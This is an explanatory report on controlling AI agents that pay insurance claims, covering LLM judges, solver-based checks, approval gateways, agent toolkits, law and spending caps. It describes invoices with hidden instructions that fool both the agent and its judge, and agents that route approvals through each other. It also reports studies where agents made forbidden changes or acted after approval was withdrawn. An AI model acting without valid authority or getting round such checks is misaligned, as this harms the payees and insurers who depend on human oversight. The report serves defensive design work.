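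The researchers tested the judges on 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each application, a mix of ordinary cases and attacks, with correct answers prepared in advance. The table gives the share each model classified correctly.

| Model | HR inputs | HR outputs | Security inputs | Security outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 71% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 59% | 66% | 61% |
| Gemma 1B | 40% | 32% | 42% | 41% |

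Kholkar and Ahuja argue that GPT-4o's scores are good enough for a first line of defence that blocks many bad requests and sends unclear ones to people. The published figures do not show this, because they combine missed violations with false alarms. A judge with 71% accuracy on outputs might let through most of the bad letters or block many good ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better. The researchers also put more work into prompts for GPT models, which may explain part of the gap between the models.

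### Safety, false alarms and delay

Kumar and colleagues describe the errors that judges make in more detail. They tested fast commercial filters, small trained classifiers, and general language models acting as judges, which they gave three kinds of prompt. The simple prompt listed ten types of forbidden content. The detailed prompt added definitions and examples, and the reasoning prompt also told the model to work through the request in four steps before deciding.

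They measured the results with F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect filter scores 1. The privacy filter used on Joan Pratt's file had a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%, so it would score 0.67. The table shows two models' scores on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, and PHTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. The times are averages from the attack tests.

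| Judge and prompt | Disguised attacks (F1) | Harmless requests (F1) | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, detailed | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple | 0.91 | 0.87 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, detailed | 0.93 | 0.87 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning | 0.90 | 0.86 | 8.6 |

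With Gemini, reasoning improved the detection of attacks but caused many more false alarms and took over four times as long as the simple prompt. With Claude, reasoning nearly quadrupled the delay and slightly worsened the scores on both attacks and harmless requests. The detailed prompt was a better trade-off because it raised both models' scores on attacks and barely affected harmless requests. A company that writes clearer definitions for its judge may therefore gain some safety with little downside, which qualifies the researchers' "no free lunch" conclusion.

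Unlike an overcautious judge, Microsoft's Azure filter was too permissive. It scored a perfect 1.00 on PHTest but 0.01 on SAGE, a set of harmful requests.

Enkrypt AI's filter did well on both kinds of test in about a twentieth of a second, but the researchers work for Enkrypt AI, so an outside test would be more convincing. They also tested for crime, hate, sexual content and similar harms, but a judge that recognises a request for bomb-making instructions may still misapply an exception for hidden leaks.

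How much delay matters depends on the action. A customer in a live chat would notice an extra eight seconds before every reply. Joan Pratt's payout has to wait for an approver and a call-back anyway, so the insurer could use a slow and careful judge for it.

### Translating the policy into logic

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks use language models for reading and a solver for reasoning. A solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how the service works.

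First, a language model translates the policy. It splits the document into passages, finds the statements that express rules, and turns them into variables and logical formulas. Software merges variables that mean the same thing and looks for contradictions. A person can then review the rules in structured English and test them with sample questions. The insurer's exclusion might become:

```
if leakWasGradual and customerCouldHaveNoticed
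then not claimIsCovered
```

The second stage runs whenever the assistant drafts an answer. Three language models each translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. If the assistant writes, "Your claim is covered because the pipe burst suddenly," the premise is that the burst was sudden and the conclusion is that the claim is covered. By default, all three translations must agree. The solver then checks whether the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises. It can find that the answer is valid, contradicts the policy, or could be right or wrong depending on facts it leaves out. In the last case, the solver returns one example where the answer is right and one where it is wrong.

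The solver does not make reasoning errors, but it depends on two translations. One is the translation of the policy when the insurer sets up the system, which the model may get wrong. An and colleagues saw this with the airline Ryanair's refund policy, which first denies refunds to people who did not travel on a flight that operated and later lists exceptions. The translation turned the general statement into an absolute rule, which conflicted with the rule for passengers who were denied boarding.

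The models may also mistranslate the answer. A language model still has to read Joan Pratt's email and decide whether the precise-looking variable `customerCouldHaveNoticed` is true or false, so the difficult judgement now happens during the translation.

Translating English into logical formulas is especially hard for small models. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, trained a small open model to do it quickly. On a set of general logic problems, its first formula was correct 44% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts was correct for 55% of problems. It took a median of about 4 seconds, compared with nearly 17 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

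An and colleagues tested the full Amazon service three times on each of 563 answers to questions about written policies. They had altered some answers to make them wrong, for instance by removing a necessary condition. No one had corrected the translated policies by hand. The table compares the strictest version of the service with two ways of using language models as judges.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
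|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Three judging calls that must agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
| One judge with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

An and colleagues emphasise a measure they call soundness, which is 99.4% here:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)

A guardrail can score well on this measure by approving very little, and would score 100% by approving nothing. The researchers acknowledge this and also report recall, which was 14.9%. About one in eighteen of the service's approvals was wrong, only modestly better than the judges' rate. It made few wrong approvals largely because it approved few answers.

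AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses, a figure buyers could easily misunderstand. In An and colleagues' test, accuracy in the ordinary sense was 42.4%, the share of all verdicts that were right. The advertised figure is much closer to their soundness score.

The researchers argue that a refusal to approve need not be a failure, because the assistant can revise its answer or pass the question to an employee. The solver's examples help the assistant revise. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the service's approval rate from 9% to 46%. Checking the translated policy also helps. After people spent several hours correcting the Ryanair policy, recall rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. That test had only 62 items, and the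 reviewers had used some of them while making corrections.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announced tools to automate more of this work. An insurer would still need someone who knows what "could have noticed" means in its claims department.

According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service checks statements in text and returns findings but doesn't block anything. The insurer's own software would have to hold the letter. The service also ignores facts for which the policy has no variable. AWS gives the example of a student who says that a fake doctor's note allows them to hand in homework late. The check may approve the statement if no variable records whether the note is genuine. With three model calls, each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

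### When the judge makes the same mistake

A second model is much less useful if it misunderstands the policy in the same way as the first. An and colleagues give an example with a park's admission fees. A senior citizen with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, when entry costs $37.50. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax brings the total to $35.75, so the visitor seems to be 35 cents short.

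The park also sells credits for 60 cents that each cover a dollar of the fee. Using credits limits the discount to 25%, which raises the fee to $38.125. But $9 worth of credits covers $15 of that fee, so the total with tax falls to about $35.34, which the visitor can afford. The solver found this counterexample, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both wrongly accepted a chatbot's answer that the visitor didn't have enough money.

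The judges' scores in the same study suggest that such overlaps are common. A single judge approved 6.3% of the wrong answers. If three judges made mistakes independently at that rate, all three would approve about one wrong answer in 4,000. When An and colleagues required three judging calls to agree, the calls still approved 5.4% of the wrong answers. Evidently, most of the wrong answers approved in one call were also approved in the other two.

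In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) found something similar with tool calls. Im ran agents on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench and recorded every change to the database. In 11 runs, the agent made a change that the policy forbade. A judging model passed 10 or all 11 of those runs, depending on whether it had the policy and the transcript, and a stronger judge passed 6. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether a change should have happened with whether one did.

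Eleven runs is a small number, and the simple program had an advantage because it knew whether each task called for a change, which an insurer rarely knows in advance. Im also found that the judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2% of cases, so getting the same verdict twice is weak evidence that it is right.

A claimant who hides a line in an invoice to mislead the assistant may also mislead the judge, since both models receive the same text. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple prompt scored 0.98 on one set of advanced attacks but 0.55 when attackers buried their instructions in very long prompts. Reasoning raised the second score to 0.77. The Amazon service offers no defence against such attacks because it checks whatever text it receives, and AWS advises customers to add a separate filter.

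Giving the judge less to read can leave out facts it needs. Im added checks that reviewed a digest of the evidence before the agent could act, and they did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. The digest left out the order's status and the customer's authentication, so the checks rejected valid requests. Similarly, if an insurer protected its judge by showing it only the draft letter, the judge might not be able to tell whether the recipient was Joan Pratt or the flooring firm.

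Supporters of judging models reply that a company can combine judgement with fixed rules by writing payment limits in a policy engine and using a model for the rest of the policy. It matters most which of the two can overrule the other. If the model can only add holds, and never remove one that the policy engine has imposed, a fraudster gains little by deceiving it about the £4,200, because the payout will still need an approver and a call-back.

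The two can also work together within one rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that records which messages, files and tool results may have influenced each action. Its rules can use that history, for example by blocking an email to an outsider if the agent has read both an untrusted document and a confidential file. With such a rule, the insurer could hold any letter to the flooring firm that the assistant wrote after opening the hospital letter, even if no filter recognised the health details.

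It would also hold many harmless letters. FORGE allows a rule to call a classifier, so the insurer could hold letters only if a model also finds health details in them. That would save work, but a letter would get through whenever the model missed a phrase such as "can't lift anything until March". There may be few letters to third parties, so the insurer could keep the stricter rule for those and use a judge alone for letters to the customer.

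Even with layering, the decisions that code cannot make depend on the judge alone. If Joan Pratt had claimed £480 for a gradual leak, the amount would have been under the limit, and a judge that misread the exclusion could have let the payment through. The insurer could instruct the judge to hold every doubtful claim, but each false alarm would add a payout for an employee to review.

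## The case for human sign-off before money moves

The insurer can correct a badly worded letter, but it can't cancel an ordinary British bank transfer once the money has gone. It can only ask the receiving bank to return the money, and a fraudster may already have moved it. People who favour sign-off give this as their main reason for having a person decide on Joan Pratt's £4,200 payment before it is sent.

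Supporters of human sign-off also want a person to be accountable for the payment, because an insurer can't hold a model responsible in the same way. If the payout turns out to be wrong, an auditor can ask the approver what they checked, and the insurer can retrain or dismiss an approver who checked nothing.

### Separation of duties

Companies had payment controls long before they had AI agents. One is separation of duties, which divides a task so that no one person can complete it alone, as when a company requires two signatures on a cheque. A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice, and the second person may also notice honest mistakes. Maker-checker applies this to a single transaction by having one person enter the payment and another release it.

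Separation of duties also covers jobs that people do at different times. *Segregation of duties*, from New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, gives examples. Employees who can create supplier records can't also process invoices, and the same employee can't make, approve and reconcile credit card payments. The rule on supplier records matters because whoever approves an invoice usually relies on those records. Without it, an employee could add a fake supplier with their own bank account, process its invoices and pay themselves without any mismatch in the records.

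An agent that can create a payee, approve an invoice and release the money undoes both controls, because it makes and checks the same payment and writes the records anyone else would use to check it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) warns that such an agent can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity. Agents already do much of this work. Microsoft's agents for its Business Central accounting software can automate supplier payments from end to end, according to Braintree's *Keeping the human in the finance loop* (2026). O'Bannon's *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (2026) reports that 67% of finance teams use AI in accounts payable, but only 39% have built the operating model to do so at scale.

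The claims assistant could cause the same problem with less access. The policy engine looks up Joan Pratt's account in the insurer's own records, which works as long as the assistant can't edit them. If the assistant can save a new account as "known" or mark a call-back as done, the engine will be checking its request against its own entries.

Giving each job to a different agent may not help. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) quotes an analysis noting that people cannot approve their own requests but agents can, "by routing through each other". If one agent requests the payout and another approves it, a hidden instruction in the invoice may fool both. The steps may also happen in different programs, each with its own agent and permissions. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* asks companies whether they would detect a breach spread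 across Salesforce, Oracle, SAP and Workday if no single system's records showed anything wrong.

### Choosing which payments need sign-off

Few companies could have a person approve every payment, so most set thresholds. The insurer's limits of £500 and £10,000 are typical. EPC Group, a consultancy, recommends a similar scheme in which the agent acts alone up to one amount and needs a person's approval up to a higher one. Above that, the agent may not even draft the payment. EPC Group also recommends using separate identities, with no overlapping permissions, to propose and approve payments.

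*Provable Compliance* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month. Before a $3,800 payment goes through, the system reserves that sum from the month's allowance so that two simultaneous payments can't both use the same remaining funds.

The amount alone is a poor guide to risk. A £300 payout to an account that changed yesterday may deserve more attention than a £3,000 payout to a builder the insurer has paid for years. The call-back rule therefore applies whatever the amount. BDO's *Modernizing Segregation of Duties* advises companies to rank conflicts between duties by their size, exposure to fraud, number of transactions and effect on operations. Where a team is too small to separate every duty, it suggests controls such as an independent review.

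Rules that exempt "low-risk" items can be badly wrong. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) tried one on records of 236,532 machine translations that people had reviewed before publication on Wikipedia. The rule skipped review for short passages on low-risk subjects that passed checks on terms and structure. People had changed roughly 63% of the extra passages the rule would have let through. Some of those edits may have been matters of taste, so 63% isn't an error rate, but the passages were clearly less safe than the exemption implied.

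The insurer could run the same test before raising its automatic limit to £1,000. It would count how many past payouts between £500 and £1,000 the approvers had refused or changed.

### How a sound sign-off works

A sign-off has to connect one person's decision to one payment. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) propose a two-part test. An attacker who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action the system carries out.

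European payment rules already apply the second part to online payments. The code a customer enters to approve a payment must be tied to the amount and payee the customer sees, and changing either makes the code invalid. The rule concerns customers and their payment providers, but it is a good model for approvals inside an insurer.

The assistant proposes a payment of £4,200 for Joan Pratt's payout. The gateway holds the tool call, and only the gateway has the password for the payment system. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain why this matters more with agents. Previously, the person who approved an action usually held the login that carried it out, so nothing happened without their approval. An agent may have that login itself while the approver looks at a separate screen. The action can then go ahead without approval, even if the approver has refused it.

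Next, the system freezes the amount, the payee's account number and the purpose. It stores a copy of these details and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any of them change. Without this step, the approver might agree to one payment and the assistant might send another. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 flaws that the makers of three agent products have since fixed. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the software did. For example, the coding tool Cursor asked people to approve a command but didn't show some of its arguments, the extra instructions that determine what a command does.

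The approver then needs to see the frozen payment alongside the insurer's own records:

| On the approver's screen | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | £4,200 | The frozen request |
| Account | Ends in 3071, never paid before | The frozen request, payment records |
| Purpose | New kitchen floor after a burst pipe | Claim file |
| Flooring firm's invoice | £4,200, with a link to the original | Claim file |
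| Already paid on this claim | £0 | Payment records |
| Call-back on account 3071 | Not done yet | Call log |
| Assistant's explanation | "Customer changed banks, details verified" | The model, marked as unchecked |

An approver who saw only the last row would think someone had already confirmed the account. The assistant might have invented the claim or copied it from a line a fraudster hid in the invoice. Bindschaedler and colleagues' design also stores the evidence shown to the approver and the version of the software that displayed it, so an auditor can later reconstruct the screen.

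The approver signs off with a credential that the assistant doesn't hold, such as a key on their phone. If typing "yes" in the assistant's chat were enough, anyone who could post there could approve the payment. An assistant that works inside an employee's logged-in browser might be able to click the approval button itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues see a similar problem in coding tools, which typically run commands with access to the user's logins. The system should also check who prepared the claim, so that an employee who edited it can't also approve it.

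The approval covers this payment once and expires if unused. Otherwise, the assistant could pay Joan Pratt twice, for a total of £8,400, or release the money months later, after she had withdrawn the claim.

It is hard to ensure that a payment happens only once, because the connection can fail just after the gateway sends it, and the gateway may then have no confirmation that the money went out. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the gateway tries again with the same reference number, which it computes from the approval record. The payment system can then recognise the repeat and ignore it, if it supports this.

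*Provable Compliance* requires both approvers of a payout above £10,000 to approve the same fingerprint. Otherwise, one might approve a request for £12,000 and the other a corrected request for £15,000, and a system that checked only the number of approvals would count two.

Just before paying, the gateway rechecks the approval and the facts behind it. It then logs the request, the evidence, the approver's decision, the version of the rules and the result. Without that log, the insurer couldn't show an auditor why it paid, but the log doesn't replace the check. As Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, the entry "Alice approved" doesn't identify what she approved.

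### When the account changes after approval

Suppose that on Monday morning an approver signs off a £4,200 payment to the account ending in 3071, and an employee plans to call Joan Pratt that afternoon. At noon, an email in her name gives a different account, ending in 8846, and the assistant updates its request to use the new account.

If an insurer's software ties approvals to claim numbers, it will accept Monday's approval even if the payment now goes to a different account. If it ties each approval to a fingerprint of the request's details, including the account, the changed request no longer matches, so the gateway holds it and asks the approver again.

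The fingerprint must include the account number. Some payment tools take a customer's name and look up the account when they pay. If the account changed after approval, the request would still read "pay Joan Pratt £4,200", its fingerprint would stay the same, and the money would go to 8846. Five of the flaws that Santos-Grueiro collected involved a later change like this. In one, a person's approval to run a script stayed valid after someone rewrote the script.

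Separate checks can also approve a payment that nobody fully checked. Suppose an employee calls Joan Pratt before the noon email, and she confirms 3071. The approver then receives the updated request for 8846, assumes that the call-back covers it, and signs off. A system that looks for one approval and one call-back on the claim will find both and pay the fraudster. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling, and would require all the records to refer to the same payment. In the insurer's case, the gateway's last check should be:

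```
pay only if
  an approval exists for this amount, account and claim
  and it is unused, unexpired and not withdrawn
  and a call-back confirmed this same account
  and the claim is still open
  and the payment total still matches what the approver saw
```

Telling the assistant to stop if anything changes may not be enough. Santos-Grueiro tested this on 18 tasks with ordinary business services, using prompts that allowed a change only while its approval and conditions still held. During each task, the researcher withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The table shows how often two models went ahead without valid authority, out of 36 runs in each column.

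| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The models could not have detected some of the changes without a signal, so the first column doesn't measure carelessness alone. But GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool after the change in 34 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 12, which explains much of the difference between them. A service that rechecked the authority itself made no unauthorised changes, because it applied the rule the researcher used for scoring.

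Ordinary tests can miss this failure. Santos-Grueiro also took three customer-service tasks from tau-bench and withdrew approval just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models went ahead in all three of their runs, and the benchmark gave all twelve runs full marks because the final database was correct. An insurer that tests only whether the right payments went out would not discover that some lacked approval.

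Even a recheck leaves a short gap if one system stores approvals and another sends payments, since an approver might withdraw in between. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval system issues a single-use reservation for the exact payment, which the payment system uses up as it pays. If the reservation lasts for time τ and each system's clock is within ε of the correct time, then:

latest possible payment = time of issue + τ + 2ε

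If a reservation lasts 60 seconds and clocks are accurate to one second, the payment can leave no later than 62 seconds after the approval system issues the reservation. The approval itself can stay open for days while the insurer arranges the call-back.

Researchers disagree about which version of the rules should apply after a long wait. Bindschaedler and colleagues fix the version when the task begins, so that an auditor can judge the decision by the rules of the time. Santos-Grueiro counted it as a flaw when a product carried out a waiting action after its owner had tightened the policy. For payments, the insurer should record the old version but also check the payment against the current one. Otherwise, it could send a payout to a suspicious bank that its managers had banned while the request was waiting.

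None of these steps shows that the approver was right. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they have not compared their design with a working approval system. Their program for checking that plans include the necessary approvals made no mistakes on 999 artificial plans, but that evaluation did not test whether an attacker could get around it.

### How agent software pauses for approval

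Common toolkits for building agents can pause for human sign-off. In OpenAI's toolkit, whether to pause can depend on the details of the tool call, according to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*. A developer could therefore pause only payouts above £500. LangChain's agent software offers a similar condition. It also lets a person approve a call, edit it, reject it with feedback or respond in place of the tool, according to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*.

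Several features that are convenient for other tasks are risky for payments. In OpenAI's toolkit, an application can approve a tool for the rest of a run, and the approval lasts even if the software saves and reloads the run. If the insurer's approval screen used this option, approving Joan Pratt's £4,200 payout would also approve any later payout in the same run.

When a task resumes, LangChain's software checks again whether the condition for requiring approval holds. If it no longer does, the software runs the tool and ignores the person's answer, even if it was a rejection. So if managers raised the automatic limit to £5,000 while Joan Pratt's payout was waiting, the software could send the money after the approver had refused it. LangChain warns developers that the condition must give the same result both times.

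The approver's choice of answer also matters, because LangChain treats a "respond" message as a successful result from the tool. An approver who used that message to write "Don't pay this" would stop the payment, but the assistant might tell Joan Pratt that her money was on its way.

When several calls are waiting, LangChain's default mode matches answers to calls by their order. If the insurer's screen sorted payouts by amount and sent the answers back in that order, an approval could be applied to the wrong payout. A newer mode, which LangChain recommends for new agents, gives each call its own ID. In that mode, though, if someone sends several answers together and one is invalid, some tools can run while their calls still appear to be waiting. Answering those calls again would run the tools twice.

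Resuming can also repeat work. LangChain says its software restarts the whole step that contained the pause, so any code before the pause runs again. If a developer put a payment or an email to Joan Pratt before the approval request in that step, it would be sent twice. LangChain also advises developers to check external information again after a long pause and to confirm that the permission is still valid.

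Santos-Grueiro found that before running an approved call, OpenAI's toolkit looks up a decision tied to the call's ID and a fingerprint of its details. LangChain's software and the OpenHands coding toolkit run approved calls without rereading the approval or checking outside facts again. These findings apply to 2026 versions, and later ones may differ. The insurer can avoid relying on any of these toolkits by keeping the approval in its own payment system and using the toolkit only to pause the agent. LangChain recommends a similar approach when a company already has a separate approval system. The agent submits the payout to that system and, when it resumes, looks up the decision there instead of treating the signal to resume as approval.

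The insurer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. LangChain's software waits indefinitely. OpenAI advises developers to block sensitive cybersecurity actions if the review times out, and the same default makes sense for a payout. Blocking would delay Joan Pratt's money, so the insurer should pass an unanswered request to another approver well before it expires.

### What the law requires

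No general law in the US, the EU or the UK requires a person to approve every insurance payout. US rules on financial controls come closest to the purpose of maker-checker. The Securities Exchange Act requires companies with shares listed in the US to keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". The insurer's standing limit of £500 could count as general authorisation, and the approver's decision on £4,200 as specific authorisation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires managers to assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work.

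These laws would cover the claims assistant if the insurer or its parent company were listed in the US. One wrong payout of £4,200 would hardly affect a large insurer's accounts, but a broken limit that affected thousands of payouts might. Many companies assess their controls with a framework from COSO, a group of US accounting and auditing bodies. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) adapts the framework's 17 principles to generative AI. According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, it covers agents that carry out tasks on their own. The guidance is voluntary, but auditors will probably refer to it.

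Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the claimant rather than the insurer's money by restricting fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can still make such decisions with the person's consent or under certain other conditions, such as when a contract makes them necessary, according to the National Law Review. In those cases, the person can ask for a human to step in and contest the decision.

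Whether to pay a claim is plausibly such a decision, but Article 22 matters most when the insurer refuses. If the assistant rejected Joan Pratt's claim because it judged the leak to be gradual, no money would move and none of the insurer's sign-off rules would apply, but she could still have a strong complaint under Article 22. An insurer that wants sign-off to help with GDPR must therefore also require it for refusals and reduced payouts. Article 22 protects only people, so it does not cover payments to a supplier that is a company.

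Adding an approver may not be enough if they nearly always follow the model. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a related case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

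That ruling concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, so it doesn't settle what happens when an employee approves a recommendation from the company's own assistant. Its reasoning suggests that Article 22 would still apply if the approval were only nominal. The insurer's position would be stronger if its approvers had the evidence, time and authority to disagree, and sometimes did. Whether approvers catch mistakes in practice is a separate, empirical question.

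The UK has relaxed its version of these rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the tighter restriction now applies only to significant decisions based entirely or partly on "special category" data, which includes health information.

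Joan Pratt's file contains a hospital letter about a broken wrist, which has nothing to do with her claim for a floor. If the assistant used the letter in deciding her claim, the insurer could face the tighter restriction. Withholding the letter from the model would therefore also make the decision easier to automate lawfully.

Under the Act's section on *Automated decision-making*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, began consulting on updated guidance on 31 March 2026. The government may also define "meaningful" in later regulations, as Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* notes. Until then, a company would have a weak claim that a person made the decisions if its approver clicked through forty payouts without opening a file.

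Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, resist relying on it too readily, overrule its output and stop it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" reported. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

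Paying home insurance claims is not on that list. For insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. It also includes systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits, so a welfare office with a similar assistant would have to comply with Article 14 once the duties begin. The home insurer could use the article to guide the design of its approval screen, but the Act would not require anyone to approve Joan Pratt's £4,200.

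## The case for spending limits and monitoring instead of sign-off on each payment

An online marketplace whose agents send 10,000 small refunds a day could not have staff examine each one. At three minutes per refund, the work would take 500 hours a day, or about 67 full-time employees. Supporters of spending limits expect more companies to reach this scale. They want people to decide in advance how much an agent may spend and on what, watch the results, and stop the agent if something goes wrong.

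In *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post on a Bank of England staff blog, Munday (2026) expects agents to make payments smaller, faster and more numerous. Agents may also retry payments in unexpected ways or send too many requests, so Munday argues that payment systems need guardrails and a way to detect mistaken payments.

The Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, has also questioned universal sign-off. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers, Breeden (2026) said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to expect a person to be involved in everything an agent does. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called the speech a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks could deal with the risks of AI.

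Breeden was talking about agents that trade in financial markets or shop for consumers, and her remark leaves open which payments still need approval. The argument from volume is weaker for a home insurer. If it makes 200 payouts a day, checking each one for three minutes takes ten hours, which two employees could manage.

### From operator to observer

Sheldon Mills led a review of AI for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. *The Mills Review* (Mills, July 2026) describes five roles a person can have as an AI system takes on more of the work. The examples here apply these roles to the insurer.

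| Role | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Uses AI as a tool | An employee asks the assistant to summarise Joan Pratt's file |
| Collaborator | Plans and works with the AI | The employee and the assistant work through her policy together |
| Consultant | Guides the AI and decides on its recommendations | The assistant recommends a payout and the employee decides |
| Approver | Authorises actions the AI has prepared | The assistant prepares the £4,200 payment and the employee signs it off |
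| Observer | Monitors an AI that acts within set boundaries | The assistant pays claims within a limit and the employee reviews the results |

Supporters of sign-off want employees to approve each payment, while supporters of spending limits want them to monitor payments instead. The insurer already does both, because the assistant can pay up to £500 without sign-off.

Mills does not expect every task to reach the observer stage. The review favours more automation for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and stronger controls for valuable tasks or consequential decisions, such as paying a claim. It also warns that human oversight can weaken when reviewers are overloaded, which supports the case for limits. But to address this, Mills asks firms to specify what reviewers should see, when they can intervene and how they record a challenge, which would improve sign-off rather than replace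 it.

### Caps and wallets

Suppose the insurer tests spending limits on a small group of claims. For these claims, it drops the approver and the call-back and caps the assistant's spending at £4,500 per payment, £4,500 per payee each month, and £5,000 per day across all payees.

If the assistant misplaced a decimal point and tried to send £42,000, the cap per payment would stop it. If it paid Joan Pratt £4,200 and then tried to pay her again, the cap per payee would stop the second payment. The daily cap would limit the loss if the assistant paid many different people by mistake. A policy engine can enforce all three caps if the insurer's payment records supply the running totals.

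Without the daily cap, a fraudster could get around the cap per payee by adding more payees. Ten new accounts would raise the possible loss to £45,000. To guard against this, Dakota, a payments company, requires customers who add a payee to an agent's spending rule to also set a ceiling on the total amount or number of payments.

A company can also limit the money available to an agent. According to Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), some providers offer pre-funded "AI wallets" that let an agent pay without approval for each transaction. Card networks have announced a similar tool for shoppers, a single-purpose token that replaces the card details and has its own spending controls.

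The insurer could create a wallet by putting £5,000 in a separate bank account and giving the gateway access to no other money. If the code for the daily cap failed, the assistant still couldn't spend more than the balance. This limit holds only if the account has no overdraft and doesn't refill automatically. If software tops the account up to £5,000 every midnight, it gives about the same protection as a daily cap.

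### Signed mandates

A signed mandate limits spending, as a cap does, and also records who agreed to the limit. The best-developed version is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The shopper may be asleep when that happens, so the agent needs proof that it has permission. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps:

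1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. The shopper approves them on a trusted screen that doesn't use a language model. They contain the shopper's limits and a key that identifies the agent, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. When the price drops to $95, the shop sends the agent a signed copy of the order. The agent signs two "closed" mandates, which cover this exact order and payment.
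3. The shop checks the order against the limits on goods. The company that supplies the payment details checks the payment against the limits on spending. Both must use ordinary code for these checks, even if they use language models elsewhere.
4. If everything matches, the purchase goes ahead and the agent receives signed receipts. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what the shopper authorised.

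The limits on a payment can include an amount range, a total budget, a list of payees and a date range. AP2 also requires the agent to have a receipt showing that the previous open mandate was rejected before it presents another. Otherwise, it could buy the shoes from two shops. But AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a company should not rely on the agent to follow this rule. The company's payment system should keep a list of used mandates and refuse repeats.

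AP2 is for shopping, and the insurer would have to adapt the idea to its payouts. A mandate for the claims assistant might say:

```
signed by:      head of claims
agent:          claims assistant
each payment:   up to £4,500
total budget:   £5,000
payees:         accounts listed on open claims
expires:        6 pm today
```

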